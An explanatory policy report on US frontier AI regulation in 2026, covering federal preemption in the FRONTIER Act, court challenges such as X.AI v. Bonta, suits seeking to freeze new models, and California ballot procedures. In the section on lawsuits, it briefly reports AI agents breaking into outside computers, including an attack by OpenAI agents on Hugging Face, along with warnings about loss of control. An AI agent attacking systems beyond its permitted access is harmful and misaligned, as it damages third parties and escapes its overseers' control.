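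Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft included federal duties, which largely mirrored those state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But it would have stopped states from adding other rules on development, including rules for risks that Congress had not addressed. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned in a letter that the technology industry would use the clause to challenge state measures in court. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance.

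Meanwhile, the White House and Senate Republicans were working on a separate package. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it would combine preemption with child safety rules and protection against digital replicas. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose amendment had removed the moratorium a year earlier, was negotiating what states might get in return for giving up some of their powers.

### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

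Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them;
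- outside audits and verification, including any approval a developer must obtain before training or releasing a model;
- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for companies that merely use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchases. The ban covers fewer subjects than the June draft did, but it has no expiry date.

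The bill does not define "new". The word could mean "adopted after this act", in which case SB 53 would survive because California passed it in 2025. It could also mean "beyond what federal law requires". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the sponsors evidently meant to reach existing laws. The June draft was clearer because it would have stopped states from letting such laws "continue in effect", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. A court might well follow the sponsors' intention, but a company and a state could litigate over the word for years.

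The ban on state rules also covers more developers than the federal duties do. Those duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whereas Section 9 defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. A state could not require a catastrophic-risk audit of a model trained with 10^25 operations, even though federal law would not require one either. The new federal regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it, and each increase would free more developers from federal duties without restoring the states' power to regulate them.

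The regulator would have to issue a regulation setting minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. A later Congress could cancel that regulation under the Congressional Review Act, but states would still be unable to require more because the preemption clause is in the statute.

The clause leaves some state rules in force. It does not mention protection for employees who report dangers, so SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive. That ban matters because the bill itself gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A state ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, like the one New York removed from the RAISE Act, also falls outside the three areas unless it works through audits or prior approval. Companies would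 probably argue that the federal act preempts such a ban by implication.

### What would happen to California's incident reports

SB 53's 15-day reporting duty counts as incident reporting under Section 9(b) as introduced, and no exception covers it. If "new" includes existing state duties, California could no longer enforce this one.

The federal reporting duty would be stricter than SB 53's, but it would reduce California's control over developers. A developer would have to report an incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. It would have to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, whereas SB 53 covers such a theft only if it leads to death or injury. The maximum fine would be $1 million for each day of a violation. A state attorney general could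 opt in to receive the reports and could sue developers who failed to file them.

Timing is a more serious problem. Section 9 has no delayed start, so the ban on state rules would take effect when the president signed the bill. The regulator would have 180 days to set up the system for receiving the 72-hour reports. If it took that long, a developer that lost control of a model in the third month might not have to report it to California and might have no federal system to report it to, unless the incident was dangerous enough to trigger the 24-hour rule. Large developers would have at least a year before they had to publish a federal safety framework. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

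On November 19, Trahan announced a switch to floor preemption, which displaces weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones in force. The federal minimum wage works this way, since states may require employers to pay more but not less. The table applies both versions to California's duty and to two others.

| State reporting duty | Section 9(b) as introduced | Floor preemption |
|---|---|---|
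| California now: 15 days | Probably displaced | Probably displaced, because the federal deadline is shorter |
| New York and Illinois: 72 hours | Probably displaced | Unclear, because the deadlines match |
| A future California law: 48 hours | Displaced | Probably stands |

Either wording could therefore override California's present duty. Under a floor, California could restore the duty by shortening the deadline, whereas under Section 9(b) as introduced, it would have to persuade Congress.

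Some comparisons will be harder. A report to California's emergency office might help local officials respond faster, which arguably makes it more protective even if it arrives later than the federal one. Congress would also have to say whether courts should compare individual duties or whole laws. SB 53 has no audit requirement, so a court comparing whole laws might find it weaker than the federal act and displace even its stronger parts. Trahan had released only a summary of the change by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

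In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthropic said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

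### One national standard or many state laws

The best argument for a single standard is that a developer trains a frontier model once and releases it everywhere, so a strict rule in California affects users in Texas, who cannot vote for California's legislators. State borders would not contain an AI-assisted attack either. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, says the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

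Companies add that differing rules cost money, especially for small firms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and states enacted 131 of them. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it gives little idea of what a few large developers would save if Congress displaced only the three frontier laws.

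Those laws are also similar enough that a developer could often comply with all of them by following the strictest. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found in September that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not occurred, and that proposals aimed at developers mostly concerned transparency. States have since added some real differences, such as Illinois's audit. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, gave a better example of conflict when he described laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. But the FRONTIER Act would not solve that problem, because it would let states keep their rules protecting minors.

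Defenders of state laws argue that states have acted while Congress has not, and that each can try a different approach before Congress chooses one. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the proposed freeze. Colorado's first act showed that a state that moves quickly can still write flawed rules. But a state can correct a mistake without waiting for the rest of the country, while Congress would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to correct a mistake in a national law.

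Whether Congress sets a ceiling or a floor matters if the federal rules prove too weak, because states could add protection only under a floor. A floor would not let states loosen a federal rule that proved needlessly strict, however, and companies might still face several sets of rules. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, suggests that Congress should match the strongest state protections, so that states would have less reason to add their own. Companies would then get more uniform rules, but stricter ones than many of them want.

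### The position before the new Congress

Support in Congress for a federal ceiling on state AI laws had weakened by early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues found on December 4 that none of the three main frontier AI bills, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would preempt stronger state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might advance the bill without him, and that it would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

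Trump can veto a bill that leaves stronger state laws in place, and the new Democratic majorities can refuse to pass one that preempts them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts new bills on frontier safety but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under divided government. AP reports that the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord on AI regulation with Trump in September, but the accord is voluntary and cannot preempt state laws.

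States are therefore likely to keep writing their own rules for now. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia plans to bring his Utah bill back in the coming session. If the FRONTIER Act passed as first introduced, it would probably block the bill's requirements for safety plans and incident reports but leave its requirement for child protection plans in place. If the federal law set only minimum standards, Utah could also keep the incident reports by cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to less than 72 hours.

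## Courts that suspend or strike down AI rules

A judge can block a state AI law that Congress has left alone. Courts cannot start a case themselves, so somebody has to sue, usually a company that the law regulates. The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force can also bring cases. The judge then decides whether the legislature had the power to pass the law, not whether the law is sensible.

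A company that wins such a case loosens the rules for itself and often, in practice, for its competitors. In 2026 other plaintiffs, including Florida's attorney general and a group of nonprofits, asked courts to stop companies from developing new models. Such an order would tighten the rules without new legislation.

### What a court can do to a rule

A court can suspend a rule while it considers a challenge. A temporary restraining order usually lasts days or weeks, and a preliminary injunction lasts until the judge reaches a final decision. If the challenger wins the case, the court declares the rule unlawful and permanently forbids the government to enforce it. Lawyers call this striking the law down, but the text remains in the statute until the legislature repeals it, and the government can enforce it again if a higher court reverses the decision.

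A court can also narrow a rule by interpreting it to require less. If a law required a "summary" of training data, a judge could hold that a few paragraphs are enough, which might remove the constitutional problem. Federal judges are cautious about doing this with state laws, because a state's own courts have the last word on what its statutes mean.

An injunction may protect only the company that sued. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges generally may not suspend a government policy for everyone when an order covering the plaintiffs would give them complete relief. A state that lost to one AI developer could therefore still enforce the same law against the others, though it would probably lose to them too if their cases came before the same appeals court.

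The Court of Justice of the European Union can annul an EU law, but a company normally has only about two months after the law's publication to request this. For the AI Act as first adopted, that period ended in 2024. A provider can still challenge a European Commission decision against it, such as a fine or an order to withdraw a model, and argue as part of that challenge that the act is invalid.

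American courts apply a four-part test to requests for a preliminary injunction, which the Supreme Court set out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The challenger must show that:

1. it will probably win the case;
2. it will probably suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, meaning harm that money cannot later repair;
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides favors an injunction;
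4. an injunction would be in the public interest.

The Supreme Court treats even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm, so the first condition usually decides free speech cases under the First Amendment.

A suspension can last a year. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, suspended a California law on climate-risk reports about six weeks before the first ones were due, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements* (2025). The court did not rule on the law's probable validity until November 2026. If an AI law were suspended for that long, developers might release several new models in the meantime. Even if the state later won, it could not recover the warnings that the public or regulators would have received.

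### X.AI v. Bonta

The leading case on AI disclosure concerns California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems publicly available in the state to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The statute lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information. The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022. It has no size threshold, so it also covers small developers exempt from California's frontier law, SB 53 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

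Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and asked for a preliminary injunction. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes his order at length.

xAI's main claim was that the state was forcing it to speak. It also accused California of trying to influence Grok's viewpoints by targeting the data behind them. Judge Bernal found nothing in the statute to support that accusation, and noted that xAI had taken its evidence of a campaign against biased data from a labor federation that backed the bill. He concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI products. Somebody who wants medical advice, for instance, might want to know whether a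 model learned from medical data.

xAI's second claim relied on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Trade secrets can count as property, but xAI described the industry's secrets in general terms and did not show what was distinctive about its own datasets. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance must reveal secrets. The claim is more plausible for older models, because a company that released a system in 2022 could not have known that the state would later require it to describe the data.

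xAI also argued that the law was too vague, since the statute does not define terms such as "dataset". Judge Bernal replied that the company had used the word with ease throughout its own complaint. He left open some harder questions, such as whether data used in "development" includes more than data used in "training", until the parties could present more evidence.

The ruling was a limited victory for California. Judge Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning its free-speech claim, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires. The state might still lose if evidence shows that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law demands more than necessary.

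xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in a brief quoted by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Three judges of the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. They appeared skeptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and cited recent decisions of their court upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports. The court had not published a decision by November 28. The duty to post summaries meanwhile remains in force, and Judge Bernal has paused his part of the case.

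### Three levels of First Amendment scrutiny

Judges do not treat all regulation of speech alike. They first classify the speech, and the classification determines how much the government must prove.

| Test | Where courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that compel noncommercial speech or target a viewpoint | A compelling interest, and a rule narrowly tailored to serve it |
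| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | Most regulation of commercial speech | A substantial interest, and a rule that directly advances it without going further than necessary |
| The *Zauderer* test (1985) | Required disclosure of factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest, and no undue burden |

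xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which governments usually lose, while California and its supporters want the most lenient test available. Judge Bernal thought the summaries might well satisfy *Zauderer*, a test governments usually pass, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could reach beyond training data and undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all depend heavily on disclosure. Transformer adds that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for lawsuits. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation considers a victory for xAI unlikely but potentially very damaging.

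The danger to the other states is less direct than the article's title implies. A Ninth Circuit decision binds federal trial courts in the western states but not in New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits. Judges there could follow or reject its reasoning.

### How SB 53 would fare

A recent climate case gives the best indication of how the Ninth Circuit might treat SB 53. On November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the court ruled on three reporting duties under two California laws. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that the judges divided them by the kind of statement each required:

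- Companies must report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court treated these figures as factual commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and left the duty in force.
- Companies would also have had to report emissions by their suppliers and customers. The court found these too remote from a company's own business to be commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and held the duty probably unconstitutional.
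- Climate-risk reports would have required predictions about a company's future and judgments on a contested subject. They also probably failed strict scrutiny.

The vote was 2–1, and the dissenting judge would have blocked even the reports on companies' own emissions. The Supreme Court or a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit could still change the result.

AB 2013 resembles the first duty because it has a developer describe facts about its own product. SB 53 is more mixed. The table applies the reasoning in *Sanchez* to SB 53's main provisions, assuming a court would accept the analogy.

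| Duty under SB 53 | Closest parallel in the climate case | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses | A company's own emissions | Probably survives |
| Report serious incidents to the state | A company's own emissions | Probably survives |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Climate-risk reports | Uncertain |
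| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Climate-risk reports | Most exposed |

A compelled-speech challenge would probably not affect SB 53's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers, because the ban does not require a company to say anything. The law's severability clause would also preserve any duties the court upheld.

California could distinguish a safety framework from a climate-risk report because a developer writes the framework about its own procedures, chooses its own methods, and may redact trade secrets from the published version. The state also has an unusually strong interest if the information could help prevent mass deaths. Under strict scrutiny, however, California would also have to show why publication was necessary, and a company could argue that sending the framework confidentially to a regulator would protect the public just as well. That argument would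 be much weaker under intermediate scrutiny, because the state need not choose the least burdensome method.

### Would a licensing law survive?

A law requiring official permission to release a model would restrict developers far more than SB 53 does. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) still expect American courts to uphold such a law if Congress drafts it carefully. Both work for organizations concerned about dangerous AI and favor these laws in principle, but their paper mainly examines how a company might defeat them.

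A license raises a constitutional problem if it is a prior restraint, a measure that stops speech before anyone can hear it. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model, which researchers write and discuss, but not the weights that training produces. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about encryption software. In their reading, the Ninth Circuit protected source code as a way for people to communicate, but did not extend that protection to the machine-readable code that runs on a computer. Weights are more like machine-readable code, because hardly anyone reads them to learn what another person thinks.

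Even if a court regarded a model's release as speech, Mark and Scher expect it to accept licensing as an "administrative" prior restraint, which can be lawful if the procedure protects applicants. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and a judge to review the decision promptly. A license for AI models would be legally strong if the statute listed the safety criteria, gave the regulator 60 days to decide, and let a refused developer go straight to court, but much weaker if officials could withhold approval for as long as they felt uncomfortable.

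In *Bernstein*, a Ninth Circuit panel held in 1999 that the encryption licensing scheme was unconstitutional because it gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent for either side.

Mark and Scher are more doubtful about classifying AI research, which would make publishing certain discoveries illegal. Courts would probably treat this as a classic prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

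The test comes from the *Pentagon Papers* case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under that test, the government would find it hard to suppress a paper on a more efficient training method, because before any disaster someone would have to read the paper, obtain chips, train a model and then lose control of it or misuse it. The government could more easily justify suppressing detailed instructions for an attack that a reader could carry out immediately.

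Mark and Scher suggest the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts publication of nuclear weapons research, as a precedent for AI. But the government has seldom tested that power against a publisher. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. AI researchers around the world often work on similar ideas at the same time, so an American ban on publication might run into the same problem.

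### The major questions doctrine

Courts can also strike down a federal agency's rule under the major questions doctrine. They presume that Congress has not given an agency power over a matter of vast economic or political importance unless the statute clearly says so. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a rarely used provision to move electricity generation away from coal.

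Suppose the Commerce Department relied on the Defense Production Act, the basis for Biden's reporting duty, to forbid large training runs without a license. A court would look for a clear grant of power to license AI development, and probably would not find one in a law that Congress wrote in 1950 to secure military supplies. The MONITOR Act would avoid the problem by expressly creating the licensing power. The doctrine limits federal agencies and presidents, so it does not threaten SB 53, which a state legislature passed itself.

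Mark and Scher regard these administrative limits as the largest obstacle to licensing, ahead of the First Amendment. Even with a clear statute, proposing a rule and taking public comments on it may take longer than developing a new model. They also advise Congress to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because the Constitution requires fair procedure before the government takes an entitlement away.

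Rulings since the paper appeared mostly support its position on federal authority. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that an economic emergency law did not authorize the president to impose tariffs. Biden's planned rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies had relied on the same law. Only three of the six justices in the majority used the major questions doctrine, while the other three reached the result by ordinary statutory interpretation. Judges who dislike the doctrine could therefore still rule against an agency that stretched an old statute to cover AI.

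The free-speech rulings of 2026 are harder to apply, because they concern disclosure and no American court has yet reviewed a licensing law for frontier models. *Sanchez* does raise a possible problem for Mark and Scher's proposal, which would have developers make a "safety case", a reasoned argument that a model is safe, before release. If a licensing law also required developers to publish the safety case, a court might compare it to the predictive climate reports that probably failed strict scrutiny. Companies would have a weaker objection to submitting it confidentially to the regulator, as drug companies do when they seek approval for a medicine.

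### Suits to freeze new models

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want the court to ban each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* reports that the order they seek would also prohibit work on AI that continuously improves itself without human oversight.

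The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and violating state policies on frontier AI safety and computer security. They cite incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computers, including a July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and they quote the companies' own warnings. A separate California law prevents a developer from escaping liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own.

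The plaintiffs must first show that they have standing, a legally sufficient stake in the dispute. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The four groups allege that they had to divert resources from other work to address the threat from AI, as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports. This may be enough in California, where the state supreme court held in 2023 that an organization can qualify if it spends staff time countering a threat to its mission, provided the work isn't just preparation for the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court took a stricter view of similar claims in federal court in a 2024 case about an abortion drug, so the choice of a state court was probably important.

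Proof of imminent harm will be harder. The executives' warnings are useful evidence, but most give no date. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. A judge could not infer from that what will happen if his company trains its next model. The cyberattacks are more concrete, but existing models carried them out, and the proposed order would leave those models on the market. The plaintiffs need to show that the next models would soon add a serious danger. The companies can reply that a new model may have better safeguards than the one it replaces.

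The order would also be difficult to apply. A new model might be better than its predecessor at chemistry and worse at programming, and the judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable" overall. California courts may decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to make complex policy that belongs to the legislature or a regulator. The companies will probably point out that California's legislature considered catastrophic risk and chose to require disclosure in SB 53. The plaintiffs can answer that the legislature did not approve every model by doing so, because a law does not necessarily permit what it fails to prohibit.

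The title of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, which continues "Not So Fast", suggests that lawyers doubt suits of this kind. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* presents the plaintiffs' argument that a court should not wait for mass casualties before it applies the law. The argument has merit, because damages would be of little use after a disaster large enough to kill the victims or bankrupt the company. But freezing development by mistake would also do harm, and the plaintiffs have asked for a freeze that covers five companies at once.

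Florida has a simpler path to court because a statute lets its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sue over unfair practices without showing that the state lost money. On September 28, 2026, he asked a state judge to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval while the state's case continues. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that the motion quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, on "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. That statement is better evidence that the harm is imminent than a general forecast would be.

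OpenAI paused training of its most capable models three days before Florida moved for an injunction, and said it would resume only with additional safeguards. It may now argue that an order is unnecessary, while Florida wants someone outside the company to decide when training can restart. An order might not reach training in other states, because the statute Florida cites provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state". The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In October, eight other states sued OpenAI to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

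### How far judges defer to legislatures on AI risk

Judges have so far been reluctant to suspend AI laws, but the cases are weak evidence of how they would assess a catastrophic risk. In Minnesota, a federal court twice refused to block a ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, the second time on September 4, 2026, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). That law addresses an injury people have already suffered. In Colorado, the attorney general supported the order that suspended the state's first AI Act, a law he had called "really problematic", as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) notes, so the court did not have to decide how much to trust the legislature.

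Older Supreme Court decisions suggest that how much courts defer to a legislature's prediction of harm depends on the level of scrutiny. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to the law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court gave substantial weight to Congress's prediction that China might misuse Americans' data, although the government could not show that this had already happened. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it applied strict scrutiny to a California ban on selling violent video games to children. There it required direct evidence that the games caused harm and did not accept the legislature's prediction.

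Strict scrutiny would be a serious problem for SB 53, which addresses disasters that have not yet occurred. A court might ask for evidence that published safety frameworks prevent catastrophes, which nobody could supply without a history of catastrophes. Under intermediate scrutiny, California could defend the law with expert opinion, smaller incidents and the developers' own warnings. The Ninth Circuit's classification of AB 2013 could therefore influence how much uncertainty later judges let a legislature act on.

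The plaintiffs who want to freeze new models cannot ask for the same deference, because no legislature has adopted the freeze. They are asking a judge, rather than a legislature, to make the prediction and to impose a stricter limit on developers than California's lawmakers chose.

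## Popular votes on AI laws

Voters can reject an AI law simply because they dislike it, while a court needs a legal reason to block one. In California, a veto referendum lets voters decide whether a law that the legislature has just passed stands. An initiative lets them vote on a new law written by its supporters, which may restrict AI developers further or repeal existing restrictions. Campaigners and companies filed five AI initiatives for the state's November 2026 ballot, but none reached the voters.

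### How a veto referendum works

Any California voter can start a veto referendum. A company cannot do so in its own name, but it can pay for the campaign. The California Secretary of State describes these steps:

1. The proponents ask the attorney general for an official title and summary, which takes up to ten days. They have 90 days from the bill's enactment to obtain it, gather signatures and file the petition.
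2. In 2026 they needed valid signatures from 546,651 registered voters, or 5% of the votes cast for governor in 2022.
3. County officials count the signatures within eight business days. If the total reaches 546,651, the law ceases to have effect, although nobody has yet checked that the signatures are genuine.
4. The counties check a random sample. The petition fails if the sample points to fewer than 95% of the required signatures, and succeeds if it points to more than 110%. Between those figures, officials check every signature.
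5. At the next general election, voters choose "Keep the law" or "Overturn the law", and a simple majority decides.

Some statutes are exempt from referendums, including tax levies and urgency statutes. Urgency statutes take effect at once and need a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A legislature with that majority could protect an AI law from a referendum if it could explain why the law was urgent.

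Under Public.Law's *Elections Code section 9033*, a law challenged by referendum stays suspended until voters keep it, the proponents withdraw, or officials or a court find too few valid signatures. A petition can therefore help companies even if they expect to lose the vote. In 2020 California banned shops from selling most flavored tobacco, and tobacco companies paid for a referendum on the ban. In November 2022, 63.4% of voters chose to keep it, but the delay gave the companies almost two more years of sales.

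A suspension also gives opponents something to bargain with. Restaurant chains used a petition to suspend a 2022 law creating a council on fast-food wages, then withdrew the petition after the legislature agreed to a compromise. Californians rejected 30 of the 52 laws they voted on after such petitions between 1912 and 2022.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, so the 90-day period to petition for a referendum on it ended that December. A successful petition would have suspended the law until November 2026. Companies that want to overturn it now have to persuade the legislature or a court, or write an initiative. If the legislature repealed SB 53, its supporters would have 90 days to petition against the repeal. A referendum can therefore block a law that loosens restrictions as well as one that adds them.

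The delay depends heavily on when the governor signs a law. Suppose California's governor signed a law in September 2027 requiring licenses for frontier models. Opponents could suspend it by petition around January 2028, and voters would decide whether to keep it that November. If the governor signed the same law in September 2028, the petition would probably arrive too late for that year's election, and the law could remain suspended until November 2030. Developers might release several generations of models in that time.

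### How an initiative works

The drafters of an initiative also begin with the attorney general, but they have 180 days to gather signatures. A new statute needs the same 546,651 signatures as a referendum, while a constitutional amendment needs 874,641. Both requirements depend on turnout in the last election for governor, as Ballotpedia's *Signature requirements for ballot measures in California* explains, so they will change for future initiatives now that California has held another. An initiative must qualify 131 days before a general election, which meant June 25 in 2026. The next regular opportunity is November 2028.

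Most proposed initiatives in California fail. In *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025) count 2,152 proposals since the state adopted the procedure in 1911. Only 19% collected enough signatures, and voters approved 35% of the 401 that appeared on a ballot.

Under the *California Constitution* (Justia), the legislature can amend or repeal an initiative that voters have passed only with the voters' approval, unless the initiative allows otherwise. SCOCAblog's *How California lives with two legislatures* explains that this prevents a cycle in which legislators undo what voters pass and voters then pass it again. The legislature can still amend a law in the usual way if voters only upheld it in a referendum.

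| Type of law | Votes the legislature needs to amend it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary statute such as SB 53, or a law kept in a referendum | 41 of 80 in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate |
| Initiative that allows amendment by simple majority | The same |
| Initiative that requires two-thirds | 54 and 27 |
| Initiative with no amendment clause | A simple majority, followed by a public vote |

An initiative's drafters therefore decide how easily legislators can correct it later. If an AI initiative required a two-thirds vote in each house to amend it, 14 senators could block any change by the legislature, even if the other 106 legislators agreed that new models had made the law obsolete. But an initiative is still a state statute, so Congress can preempt it and courts can strike it down, as they can SB 53.

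### Places with fewer votes, and Switzerland with more

New York has no statewide veto referendum or initiative, so its voters can change the RAISE Act only by electing different legislators. Illinois voters cannot force a vote on SB 315 either. They can use an initiative only to amend the part of the state constitution that governs the legislature. In the EU, a million citizens can ask the European Commission to propose a change to the AI Act, but the Commission can refuse. Of the four places with frontier AI laws, only California lets voters repeal one directly. Colorado and Utah, where legislators have also fought over AI rules, allow both veto referendums and initiatives.

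Switzerland makes it easier to force a referendum. Opponents of a new federal law need 50,000 valid signatures within 100 days of its publication. That is about 1% of Swiss voters, compared with 2.5% of registered voters in California. Any eight of the 26 cantons can also demand a vote. Most laws do not take effect until the 100 days have passed, so a petition postpones a law's start rather than suspending one already in force. The country votes on national questions up to four times a year.

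Swiss voters rejected 78 of the 176 laws challenged by optional referendum between 1874 and November 2014, but only 26 of the 85 challenged since 1981. They cannot write an ordinary federal statute by initiative, because federal initiatives amend the constitution. So the optional referendum mainly lets voters reject laws that parliament has passed, and parliament can then try again.

### A commission to regulate frontier developers

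The most ambitious California proposals came from Alexander Oldham, who had no political experience and had worked for his family's boat chartering business. On December 1, 2025, he filed two initiatives. One would have required AI companies to file plans for serving the public interest. The other, which the Legislative Analyst reviewed in January 2026, would have created a commission to oversee frontier companies.

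Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026) would have applied only to companies that had major research operations in California, controlled a sufficiently capable model, and met two tests of size, such as a valuation above $10 billion and a training run above 10^26 operations. According to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026), a company would have had to notify a seven-member commission before expanding a system's capabilities. The commission could have limited the expansion if the company's safety plan was inadequate.

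The penalties were much harsher than the $1 million fines in SB 53. The California Legislative Analyst's Office lists fines of up to 20% of a company's California revenue and two to six years in prison for some willful violations.

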